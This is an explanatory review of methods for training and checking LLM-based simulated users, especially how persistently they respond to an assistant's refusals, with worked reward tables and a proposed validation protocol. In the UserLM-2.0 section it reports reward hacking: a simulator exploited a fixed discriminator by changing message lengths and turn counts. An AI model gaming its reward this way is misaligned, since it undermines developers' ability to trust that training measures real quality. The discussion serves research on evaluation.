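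The comparison judge scores each reply out of 3, with up to one point each for what the reply responds to, its aim and its style. The judge then deducts up to 0.75 points for each of four possible faults, including unsupported attacks.

Suppose a real customer's message gets 2.4 points, and a simulated one that accuses the shop of deliberately selling broken kettles gets 2.7 before deductions. The simulated message leads by 0.3, which gives it a rating of 5 and a reward of 0.67. If the judge sets the penalty for the invented accusation at 0.8 out of 1, the simulated message loses 0.6 points. It then trails by 0.3, which lowers its rating to 3 and its reward to 0.33.

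The penalty does not apply to every angry reply. A customer who complains about a refusal is objecting to something the shop really said, and the judge can accept her anger if it fits her earlier messages. This is a better rule for simulating resistance than a general penalty for rudeness. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not train a version without their penalty, so we can't tell from their results how much hostility it prevents.

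The researchers tested the finished simulator, Turing-RL, on people. For each of 100 users, six participants read the user's past messages and chose which of two replies the user had really written. On chat conversations, they chose the Turing-RL reply 57% of the time (±5 points), and the reply from a version with only supervised fine-tuning 49% of the time. On Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% for Turing-RL and 41% for the fine-tuned version.

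A simulator whose replies nobody could distinguish from the user's would win half the time, so 57% means the participants found this one slightly more convincing than the user. Real people sometimes write things that don't fit their usual pattern, whereas a simulator trained on plausibility may always choose something typical. In one training example, the assistant explained where rain comes from and offered to explain the water cycle. The simulator asked about the water cycle, while the real user asked whether the rain was safe to drink.

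The cap may contribute to the excess, because a rating of 5 still earns more than a tie. A cap at 4 would remove this incentive, though the researchers did not report trying it. The 57% result suggests that the replies seem slightly too typical. It does not indicate hostility, and the test had no separate results for replies to refusals.

### A discriminator that keeps learning

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* describes another way to reward realism. To train UserLM-2.0, the researchers used a discriminator, a small classifier that learns to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. They began with a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat and then trained it with GRPO. The reward for each conversation is

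$$r = \text{quality} \times (\text{coverage} + \text{naturalness} + \text{termination}).$$

Coverage is the share of the goal's parts that the user mentioned. Naturalness is 1 if the discriminator rates the conversation as more likely real than simulated, and 0 otherwise. Termination is 0.2 if the user leaves after mentioning every part, −0.2 if the user leaves earlier, and 0 if the user never leaves. Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its brief, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts writing the assistant's part, and 1 otherwise.

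These invented conversations show what the formula rewards:

| What the customer does | Quality | Coverage | Naturalness | Termination | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions everything, sounds real and leaves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Does the same but sounds simulated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Sounds real but leaves after a refusal, halfway through her goal | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
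| Sends "I want my money back" after every refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A real customer might well send the same sentence three times, but under the quality rule, a simulated user who does this gets no reward for the whole conversation. Rewording the request avoids that penalty but doesn't increase coverage, because the user has already mentioned the refund. The formula therefore keeps a simulated user on task without directly rewarding persistence after a refusal. Any realistic repetition has to come from the fine-tuning or the discriminator.

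The discriminator is useful only if it is updated as the simulator changes. In early experiments with a fixed discriminator, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns. The researchers therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps. Half of its new training data came from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones, so it could learn to detect new exploits without forgetting old ones.

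The theory of adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, explains why retraining can keep hostility in proportion. Suppose that a reaction makes up a share $p$ of real users' reactions and $q$ of simulated ones. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of both, the best probability it can assign to that reaction being real is

$$D = \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

$D$ is above 0.5 whenever the simulator shows the reaction less often than people do. In the invented example below, the simulator starts with too many threats and too few customers who leave.

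| Reaction to a refusal | Real share | Simulated share at the start | $D$ | Simulated share later | New $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 98% | 0.38 |
| Asks again calmly | 37% | 48% | 0.44 | 1.5% | 0.96 |
| Threatens | 3% | 12% | 0.20 | 0.5% | 0.86 |

At the start, only leaving earns the naturalness reward. If the discriminator stayed fixed, leaving would keep earning it until almost every simulated customer left. Retraining the discriminator takes the reward away from leaving, which has become too common, and gives it to calm requests and threats. The simulator then moves back towards the real proportions. In practice, it might overshoot again, and if threats disappear completely, GRPO has no threatening replies left to reinforce.

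The comparison of rewards supports the need for retraining. A conversation passed the naturalness test if at least one of three detectors rated it more likely human than not. The detectors included Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, and a classifier trained specifically on the simulator being tested. The last column shows the average probability, in percent, that this classifier assigned to the simulator's conversations being real.

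| Training | Conversations that passed | Score from the simulator's own classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 0.8 |
| LLM judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 1.0 |
| LLM judge, choosing between real and simulated | 24.5% | 1.0 |
| No naturalness reward | 42.0% | 6.6 |
| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 71.8% | 9.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 68.2% | 25.3 |

Rewarding naturalness with a fixed discriminator or an LLM judge made the simulator less natural than giving no naturalness reward. The simulator trained with the fixed discriminator settled on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts. This is reward hacking without hostility, and it shows that training pushes a simulator toward whatever feature most easily raises its score.

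The poor results for LLM judges don't refute Turing-RL. UserLM-2.0 used a judge with 9 billion parameters, which identified the real conversation 71% of the time with its best prompt in a preliminary check. Turing-RL's judge has 397 billion parameters, sees the user's past messages, and judges a single reply against detailed criteria. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same data, so the size of the judge, its instructions or the length of the text could explain the difference in results.

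The 71.8% pass rate is also less impressive than it looks. The classifier trained on UserLM-2.0's own output detected it more easily than a similar classifier detected the fine-tuned version (average scores of 9.4 and 25.3). Another detector, trained on all the simulators, also scored UserLM-2.0 as less human than its starting point (36.1 against 50.7). Only Pangram scored it as more human (59.2 against 50.7).

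The pass rate doesn't show this disagreement between detectors, because fooling one is enough to pass. A version trained without the termination reward passed almost as often (71.0%), although its own classifier scored it only 1.8. The RL stage clearly improved how well the simulator followed its goal, raising coverage from 76% to 88%. The researchers claim this didn't make the simulator less natural, but whether that is true depends on which detector one trusts.

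The discriminator has a more specific weakness with refusals, because it receives the goal and the user's messages but none of the assistant's. The researchers left out the assistant's messages because the real and simulated conversations involved different assistants, so a classifier could tell them apart by the assistant's style alone. Without those messages, the discriminator can't distinguish "this is useless" after a curt refusal from the same complaint after a good answer. It can learn roughly how often users are angry, but not what provokes them, unless the user's own words reveal the refusal.

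The filtered training data probably makes that rate too low as well.

### Searching for difficult users without losing the goal

Developers can also search for difficult simulated users directly. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, from October 2026, searches for users who cause problems for an agent while pursuing the assigned goal. Its LLM judge rejects those who drop the goal or become too obstructive.

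In *MIMESIS*, an exaggerated speech can score low on one part of the reward and still earn 0.80. If a rule rejects the speech outright, its other qualities cannot make up for the exaggeration. UserLM-2.0 applies the same principle to quality by multiplying the rest of the reward by a quality score, so a score of zero makes the whole reward zero.

But a filter excludes only what its rules cover. A furious customer who pursues her goal, varies her wording and answers every question would still pass. A developer who wants realistic customers would have to add a rule about unsupported attacks, like the one in the Turing-RL prompt.

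The search also changes how to interpret a failure. Suppose that one kind of user in 100 makes an assistant fail. A search that tries 300 users independently has a 95% chance ($1 - 0.99^{300}$) of finding at least one such user. This is useful for discovering a weakness, but the 95% doesn't measure how often customers will encounter it. A difficult user whose goal has been preserved is a valid test case, but she isn't necessarily typical.

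### Safeguards for replies to refusals

These results support four safeguards, but the evidence for using them after a refusal is thin.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Tested on replies to refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Track the goal separately from the mood | Anger that replaces the request | Partly: a stated failure can trigger the anger, but the main measure was whether agents completed their tasks |
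| Cap the score near the human level | Replies that become more and more extreme | No |
| Penalise attacks on claims nobody made | Invented grievances | No, and not tested separately |
| Retrain the discriminator | Reliance on one trick | No, and UserLM-2.0's discriminator can't see the refusal |

*MIMESIS* comes closer, but it has no separate results for asking again after an explanation.

A developer could adapt Turing-RL by stopping recorded conversations just after a refusal. The real and simulated users would then answer the same message, so the judge could see the refusal without the assistant's style revealing which user is real. Suppose the shop has offered a voucher, and the real customer replied "can i talk to a person about this". The ratings below are invented, and the second column repeats the advantages from the earlier example with a simple persistence score.

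| Simulated reply | Advantage with a persistence score | Rating against the real reply | Capped reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK, how do I use the voucher?" | −1.34 | 3 | 0.33 | −1 |
| "Is there really no way to get a refund?" | −0.45 | 5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| "A voucher's no use to me. I want my money back." | 0.45 | 6 | 0.67 | 1 |
| "I'm not leaving until you refund me, and everyone will hear about this." | 1.34 | 3 | 0.33 | −1 |

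Training would now make the threat less likely and both plausible requests more likely. It could make threats too rare, because a judge that prefers typical replies may reject a threat even in the few cases where the real customer made one. The user's past messages reduce this risk only if they show a similar temper. For other customers, the developer would have to assign threats in the brief, at the rate people make them after real refusals.

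## How can tuned persistence be checked against real users?

A simulated customer tuned to leave after 60% of refusals, as real customers do, may still leave at the wrong moments or accept the wrong offers. The most controlled check of realism gives the simulator a real conversation up to some point (teacher forcing) and compares its next message with what the real person wrote. Comparing whole conversations is less controlled but shows how small errors add up.

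### The same moment, two replies

In a June 2026 preprint, Chen compared messages in this way, using sales conversations in which the customers' own money was at stake. The conversations were between a Chinese matchmaking service's AI sales agent and parents looking for partners for their children. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

Most studies of simulators pay people to pursue an assigned goal, such as returning an item, so the participants never have to decide whether the goal is worth pursuing. These studies can't test what Chen calls decision fidelity, which is whether simulated users become willing, hesitant or resistant as real people do when a choice has consequences for them.

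The procedure had four steps:

1. Chen stopped each conversation at 30%, 60% and 90% of the customer's messages.
2. A prompted simulator read the real conversation up to that point, along with a profile of the parent, and wrote the next message.
3. One labelling model assigned both the real and the simulated message to a stage: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4).
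4. The simulated stage minus the real stage gave the error. Chen averaged the errors within each conversation, then compared non-buyers with buyers.

Because the same model labels the real and simulated messages, any tendency to misjudge a particular context affects them equally and cancels out. A bias that depends on style could still skew the comparison. For example, the model might mistake curtness for resistance, and real customers may write more curtly than simulated ones. Labels from another company's model showed a similar contrast in a subset of 150 conversations, which makes such a bias less likely.

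The main test covered 374 conversations. On average, simulated non-buyers were 0.40 stages too keen and simulated buyers were 0.09 stages too keen. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread within the groups, was 0.38, which is usually considered small to moderate.

| Stage | Real non-buyers | Simulated non-buyers | Real buyers | Simulated buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
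| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

Simulated non-buyers resisted about half as often as real ones and deliberated nearly twice as often, although they were no more likely to decide to buy. In one case, where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked "How much?" Simulated buyers and non-buyers resisted equally often, whereas real non-buyers resisted much more than real buyers.

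Chen's conclusion that the simulator reproduces buyers almost exactly is too strong. Simulated buyers deliberated 13 percentage points too often. Their average error was small because they were too keen at the two earlier points (+0.20 and +0.28) and too reluctant at the last one (−0.20), and these errors partly cancel out.

### Permission to lose interest

Chen then tried the obvious remedy of telling the simulator that real parents may be uninterested, stall or not answer. This cut the average error from +0.24 to −0.04. But a developer who checked only the average would have missed that simulated non-buyers were still slightly too keen (+0.10) and simulated buyers were now too reluctant (−0.19). The contrast between the groups hardly changed, with a d of 0.34 instead of 0.38. Chen's explanation is that the simulator had learned to resist but not when, so some of the extra resistance went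 to the wrong people.

The contrast is harder to interpret than Chen suggests, because even a perfect simulator would show one. Suppose two customers have had the same conversation so far, and then one writes "OK, I'll pay" (stage 4) and the other writes "Not now" (stage 0). A simulator that writes each message half the time predicts as well as the conversation allows. Yet on average it is two stages too keen for the customer who leaves and two stages too reluctant for the one who pays.

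The simulator with permission to lose interest shows this same pattern of errors, so a contrast of zero is not a fair target for a simulator that has no information about how willing the customer is. The effect probably also helps explain why the contrast grew from 0.05 stages at the first stopping point to 0.71 at the last, where the next message often reveals the decision. But it doesn't explain the original simulator's average error of +0.24, so the evidence that prompted customers are too keen is stronger than the evidence that they resist in the wrong places.

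The simulator also overstated the effect of sales pitches. After a sales pitch, 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones were considering the offer. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A sales agent trained with these simulated customers would learn that pitching works better than it does.

The study has one author and uses data from one service, and no human checked the model's labels. Chen also stopped the conversations only at points where the real customer went on to write another message, so the results show how people reply before they leave, but not whether the simulator leaves when they do.

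### Does the simulator react to what the assistant said?

A simulator can push back about as often as people do and still pay no attention to what it is pushing back against. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested this with 1,777 WildChat conversations. In each, the assistant had just challenged or endorsed a position that the user had stated. Pushback meant doubting, disputing or rejecting the assistant's message, or insisting on the original position. If $P(C)$ is the rate of pushback after a challenge and $P(E)$ the rate after an endorsement, the measure is

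$$D = [P_{\text{sim}}(C) - P_{\text{sim}}(E)] - [P_{\text{real}}(C) - P_{\text{real}}(E)].$$

A negative $D$ means that the simulator's behaviour changes less than people's. A constant tendency to push back too much cancels out.

| | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6-Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
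| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |

(The last two models answered slightly different sets of conversations, in which the difference for real users was 11.8 points.)

Luna pushed back after a challenge at the rate closest to the human one, but it pushed back just as often when the assistant agreed with it. Opus distinguished between the two situations, but pushed back more than twice as often as people did in both. The Opus result comes from only 195 conversations, but it shows why a developer should check how often a simulated user pushes back separately from whether that depends on the assistant's reply.

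About a fifth of Luna's replies to a challenge claimed that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ..."). Huang estimates that up to half of these were insistence in other words. Counting them as pushback would shrink the gap from 12 points to between 5 and 8. A label that covers only open disagreement would also miss people who persist after a refusal by rewording their request.

Luna's pushback depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. It disputed 21% of the challenges that a judge considered correct and 49% of those considered incorrect, while real users disputed 19% and 24%. A simulated customer like this would push hard against a mistaken refusal from a shop's assistant but might accept a correct one too readily, so it would be a poor test of whether the assistant can maintain a justified refusal.

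Showing Luna three real replies from similar moments brought its overall rate closer to the human one, but didn't make it more sensitive to the assistant's position.

These rates don't apply to refusals, because challenging someone's opinion differs from refusing a request. The judge also belongs to the same model family as Luna. The method can still be used for refusals, including the way Huang handled people who left. In a random sample of 300 conversations, treating silence as no pushback widened the gap to 17 points.

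### A deliberately bad assistant

Whole conversations also test how a simulator copes with its own earlier messages.

In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes. They randomly assigned about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad assistant that misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched with incomplete product information. Afterwards, participants rated how they had felt at each turn. Reported frustration was more than twice as high with the bad assistant, and satisfaction was about two fifths lower.

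The researchers then tested how simulators trained only on conversations with the good assistant would react to the bad one, a method they call counterfactual validation. A simulator that has learned how people react should express frustration, while one that only repeats its training conversations would sound as satisfied as before.

One simulator retrieved three similar real conversations before each message, and another was trained on the real conversations with supervised fine-tuning. With the bad assistant, both became more frustrated, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as real users had. A third simulator had only a prompt, which included an instruction to quit if it became too annoyed. It remained "unnaturally polite and patient", according to *ConvApparel*, Google's summary of the study (Meshi and Goldman, 2026).

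Real examples helped here but not in Huang's test, possibly because these simulators were given whole conversations, while Luna was given only single replies. A bad assistant also gives a user more to react to than one disagreement does.

A low score for human likeness doesn't show that a simulator's persistence is wrong. A discriminator gave all three simulators an average probability of only 0.4% of being human, even though two of them had adapted fairly realistically. A much simpler classifier that used only words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time.

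Meshi and colleagues used an LLM judge to measure frustration in the simulated conversations. For real participants, the judge's ratings agreed only weakly with the participants' own reports (Kendall's τ = 0.17, where 1 means the two sets of ratings have the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated). Human observers agreed with the participants no better (0.12), but they agreed much more with the judge (0.49). An LLM judge can therefore estimate how frustrated someone appears, but not how frustrated they are. Their actual frustration may determine whether they leave, even though the assistant sees only how they appear.

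The bad assistant was confusing rather than refusing requests, and participants had a reason to stay because they were working through assigned tasks. A developer could apply the same design to refusals by training a simulator on conversations with polite, explained refusals and testing it with curt ones. The developer would also need data from real users who had received curt refusals, to compare with the simulator's responses.

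### Eight dimensions

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, compare whole conversations in more detail. Their framework, realsim, gives each simulator the tasks from about 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, such as job applications and nutrition. It then compares the simulated and real conversations on eight dimensions:

- intent, such as asking for information or for a piece of text
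- feedback on the assistant's replies
- emotion
- personal information that the user reveals
- what the user seems to know about the subject
- length
- readability and vocabulary
- errors in grammar and spelling

The researchers tested seven simulators. The prompted ones praised the assistant far more often than real users did. The researchers compared the kinds of feedback using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 100 when they don't overlap. The distance from real users was 7 for UserLM, the simulator by Naous and colleagues, and between 25 and 45 for the prompted simulators. UserLM had an advantage because its training data came from WildChat, which also supplied some of the test conversations.

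UserLM did less well at deciding when to stop. The Wasserstein distance between the lengths of its conversations and those of real ones was 1.52 turns, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini with a persona written for the task. This distance is the average change in conversation length needed to make the two distributions match.

None of these figures shows whether a simulator gives up early when it should. Liu, Yun and colleagues chose real conversations with at least four user turns, made the simulators continue until the fourth turn and stopped every conversation after the tenth, so neither the real nor the simulated conversations could include someone who leaves after the first refusal. The feedback categories also don't record whether the assistant had refused anything.

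Average conversation length can be misleading even without these restrictions. With a generic persona, GPT-4o-mini averaged 7.01 turns, the same as the real users, but the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of conversation length was 0.91 turns.

### Same average, different persistence

Two groups of users can have the same average but different persistence. Suppose an assistant refuses every request, and 100 real and 100 simulated users each make between one and five requests.

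| Request | Real users who make it | Simulated users who make it | Real users who ask again after its refusal | Simulated users who ask again after its refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 45% | 80% |
| Second | 45 | 80 | 44% | 0% |
| Third | 20 | 0 | 50% | None left |
| Fourth | 10 | 0 | 50% | None left |
| Fifth | 5 | 0 | 0% | None left |

Both groups make 180 requests, an average of 1.8 per user. The last two columns show the continuation rate. If $N_k$ users make request $k$, the rate after its refusal is

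$$c_k = \frac{N_{k+1}}{N_k}.$$

About half of the real users continue after each of the first four refusals. The simulated users continue much more often than real users after the first refusal, but all of them give up after the second. An assistant that gives in to the third request would fail with 20% of real users and with none of the simulated ones.

The continuation rates show what to change in the simulator, whose worst fault is that no simulated user asks a third time. A developer who looked only at the average would leave the simulator unchanged, and one who looked only at the first refusal would make it less persistent. The Wasserstein distance between the groups is 0.7 requests per user, which shows that they differ but not where.

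Estimating the later rates precisely takes a lot of data. In this example, only 10 real users meet a fourth refusal, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate of 50% runs from about 24% to 76%. To observe 100 people at that point, the developer would need 1,000 who had met a first refusal.

### Planting known defects

Before trusting any of these measures, a developer should find out whether they notice a simulator that behaves badly. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, published in November, planted ten known defects in a simulator and checked which measures reacted. The simulated users worked with AI agents on products such as apps and documents. For each real session, the researchers ran one conversation with the normal simulator and another with a defective one, using the same agent. The defects included:

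- ending the conversation early
- approving broken work
- pursuing a different goal
- ignoring the user's requirements
- finding the agent's programming errors for it
- favouring one agent over the others

Three existing sets of measures detected six, five and six of the ten defects, while a new set by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues detected all ten. The criterion was lenient, since a set counted as detecting a defect if any one of its measures fell reliably. The same researchers also designed the defects, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds.

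Ending early is a failure of persistence, but none of the new measures that compare whole groups of users detected it. The normal simulator wrote more messages than real people did, so cutting its conversations short made their length more realistic. The normal simulator scored better in only 56% of pairs on a measure of whether each user had kept to the original requirements, when chance would give 50%. On a measure from an older set, based on how much of the real user's input the simulator had covered, the normal simulator scored better in every comparison of groups of 100 sessions.

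A user who approves broken work is like a customer who accepts a voucher they can't use. This defect improved the combined scores of the older sets. The best of the new group measures detected it perfectly when every user had it, but did no better than chance when only half did. A similar check could easily miss a simulator in which half the customers give in too readily.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. They scored how well each simulator ranked the agents, matched real users as a group and preserved each individual's goal, requirements and character. No simulator came first in all three. *MIMESIS* came joint second for matching the group, with 82 out of 100, but last for ranking the agents (27) and preserving individuals (61). It received a goal instead of a full profile, which may explain part of its low score for individuals. Even so, a simulator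 can produce users who look realistic as a group but pursue the wrong goals individually.

### When the test changes the user

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people give up sooner after an explained refusal than after a curt one. She writes one brief for a simulated customer and runs it with both refusals. Any difference in how soon the customer gives up appears to come from the wording, because the customer is the same.

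A simulated user may become a different person when the assistant changes, as Lin, Yun and colleagues warned in *The Illusion of Intervention* (May 2026). A brief leaves most facts about a person open, and the language model fills them in to suit the conversation. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. The model may portray him as a serious athlete if the coach is told to be technical, and as less active if the coach is told to speak generally. If the less active man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may be easier to please. Lin and colleagues call this change in the simulated person user drift.

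Let $A$ be the version of the assistant, $L$ the facts in the brief, $X$ all of the user's traits and $Y$ the result. The simulated average for version $a$ is

$$E[Y \mid A=a, L] = \sum_x E[Y \mid A=a, X=x, L]\; P(X=x \mid A=a, L).$$

The last factor describes who the user is, and in a simulation it can depend on $a$. In a randomised trial with people it would be $P(X=x \mid L)$, because the assistant a person is assigned can't change who they were beforehand.

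Lin and colleagues tested for drift by asking the simulated users questions whose answers the assistant could not have affected, such as their race or citizenship. Statisticians call such answers negative control outcomes. If they differ between two versions of the assistant, the simulated people differ too. In some tests, a leading statement came before a survey question, and in others an assistant spoke well or badly of a book or film. The researchers found substantial differences with several models, but the size of the drift varied a lot, and two models showed very little in the film test.

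Adding details to the brief often reduced the drift. In the survey test, answers to questions related to the subject usually reduced it, but general facts such as region and income increased it for several models. For one model, the details made little difference in the conversations about books and films.

The same could happen with refusals. After a curt refusal, the model might imagine a customer who has often quarrelled with shops. To check, the developer could ask the simulated customer, in a separate copy of the conversation, how often she complained to shops last year. Her answer shouldn't depend on the refusal, which can change her mood but not her past. The answers will vary a little by chance, so the developer should also compare two sets of runs with the same refusal to measure that variation.

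Changing the simulator's own instructions carries a similar risk. A developer who adds "don't give up easily" may get a simulated customer who is also richer, angrier or better informed about consumer law. Lin and colleagues did not test instructions about persistence, but these could likewise lead the model to add other traits that fit a persistent customer.

### A protocol for refusals

None of the studies discussed here has carried out a complete check of persistence after refusals. The following protocol is a proposal that combines parts of them:

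1. **Collect real refusals.** Find them in recorded conversations, including those that end at the refusal, and have people check a sample. Record how many times the assistant has already refused and whether it gave a reason or offered an alternative.
2. **Set some users aside.** Divide the data by person, not by conversation. Tune the simulator on one group and use the other only for the final check.
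3. **Match the moments.** Give the simulator each held-out conversation up to the refusal and let it either reply or leave. Repeat this several times and compare the continuation rates after the first, second and later refusals.
4. **Compare the replies.** Have a model or a person who doesn't know the source label each message by type of response, from rewording the request to accepting the alternative.
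5. **Compare styles of refusal.** Measure how much an explanation or an alternative changes the behaviour of real users, then do the same for simulated ones. Ask the simulated users control questions to detect drift.
6. **Run whole conversations.** Let the simulator talk to an assistant that refuses, and repeat the comparison of continuation rates.

It is important to leave some users out of the tuning data because tuning can make a simulator match the users it was tuned on. If 45% of one group ask again and the developer sets the simulator's rate to 45%, the match proves nothing until a second group asks again at a similar rate.

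The developer also needs to know how close a match to expect. Two groups of real users will differ a little by chance, and even a perfect simulator should be expected to differ from real users by about as much. Meshi and colleagues compared groups of people and found no significant differences between them, whereas all three simulators differed from people on most measures.

The labels for replies should include persistence without an explicit complaint. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 test cases built from conversations with a Chinese AI assistant in which users had given negative feedback. Users tried to recover from the bad answer in about 40% of the cases, but complained in words in only 11.5%. The bad answers were not necessarily refusals, but these figures suggest that a developer who looks only for complaints would miss much of what dissatisfied users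 do.

Styles of refusal are hard to compare using recorded conversations, because assistants may explain some kinds of refusal more often than others. The developer can adapt Kireyev's comparison of nearly identical requests, or assign the style at random in a live study.

A developer can test the protocol itself by planting defects in the simulated customer. One version could always leave after the first refusal, a second could never leave, a third could take any voucher, and a fourth could threaten the shop each time. If the continuation rates and labels don't distinguish these versions from the normal customer, the developer should not rely on them to detect subtler faults. Mixing a few defective customers into a normal group would show how common a fault has to be before the protocol detects it.

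| Part of the protocol | What researchers have done | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Matched moments | Chen compared sales messages, and Huang compared replies to disagreement | Stopping at refusals and including everyone who left |
| Continuation rates | Kireyev estimated how a first refusal affects real users | Comparing real and simulated rates after each refusal |
| Type of next message | Kireyev classified real replies to refusals | Comparing real and simulated replies with the same detailed labels |
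| Styles of refusal | Kireyev compared short and long refusals for real users | Testing whether simulated users respond to the style as people do |
| Held-out users | Naous and colleagues kept the people in their test data out of the training data | Doing this for a simulator tuned on reactions to refusals |
| Planted defects | Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested general measures | Planting defects in how users react to refusals |

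A developer could begin with how often users persist after a first refusal, since public collections such as WildChat contain many first refusals. Conversations with four or five refusals in a row are much rarer, and the people in them may be unusually determined, so estimating how often ordinary users persist after later refusals would probably require a live study.
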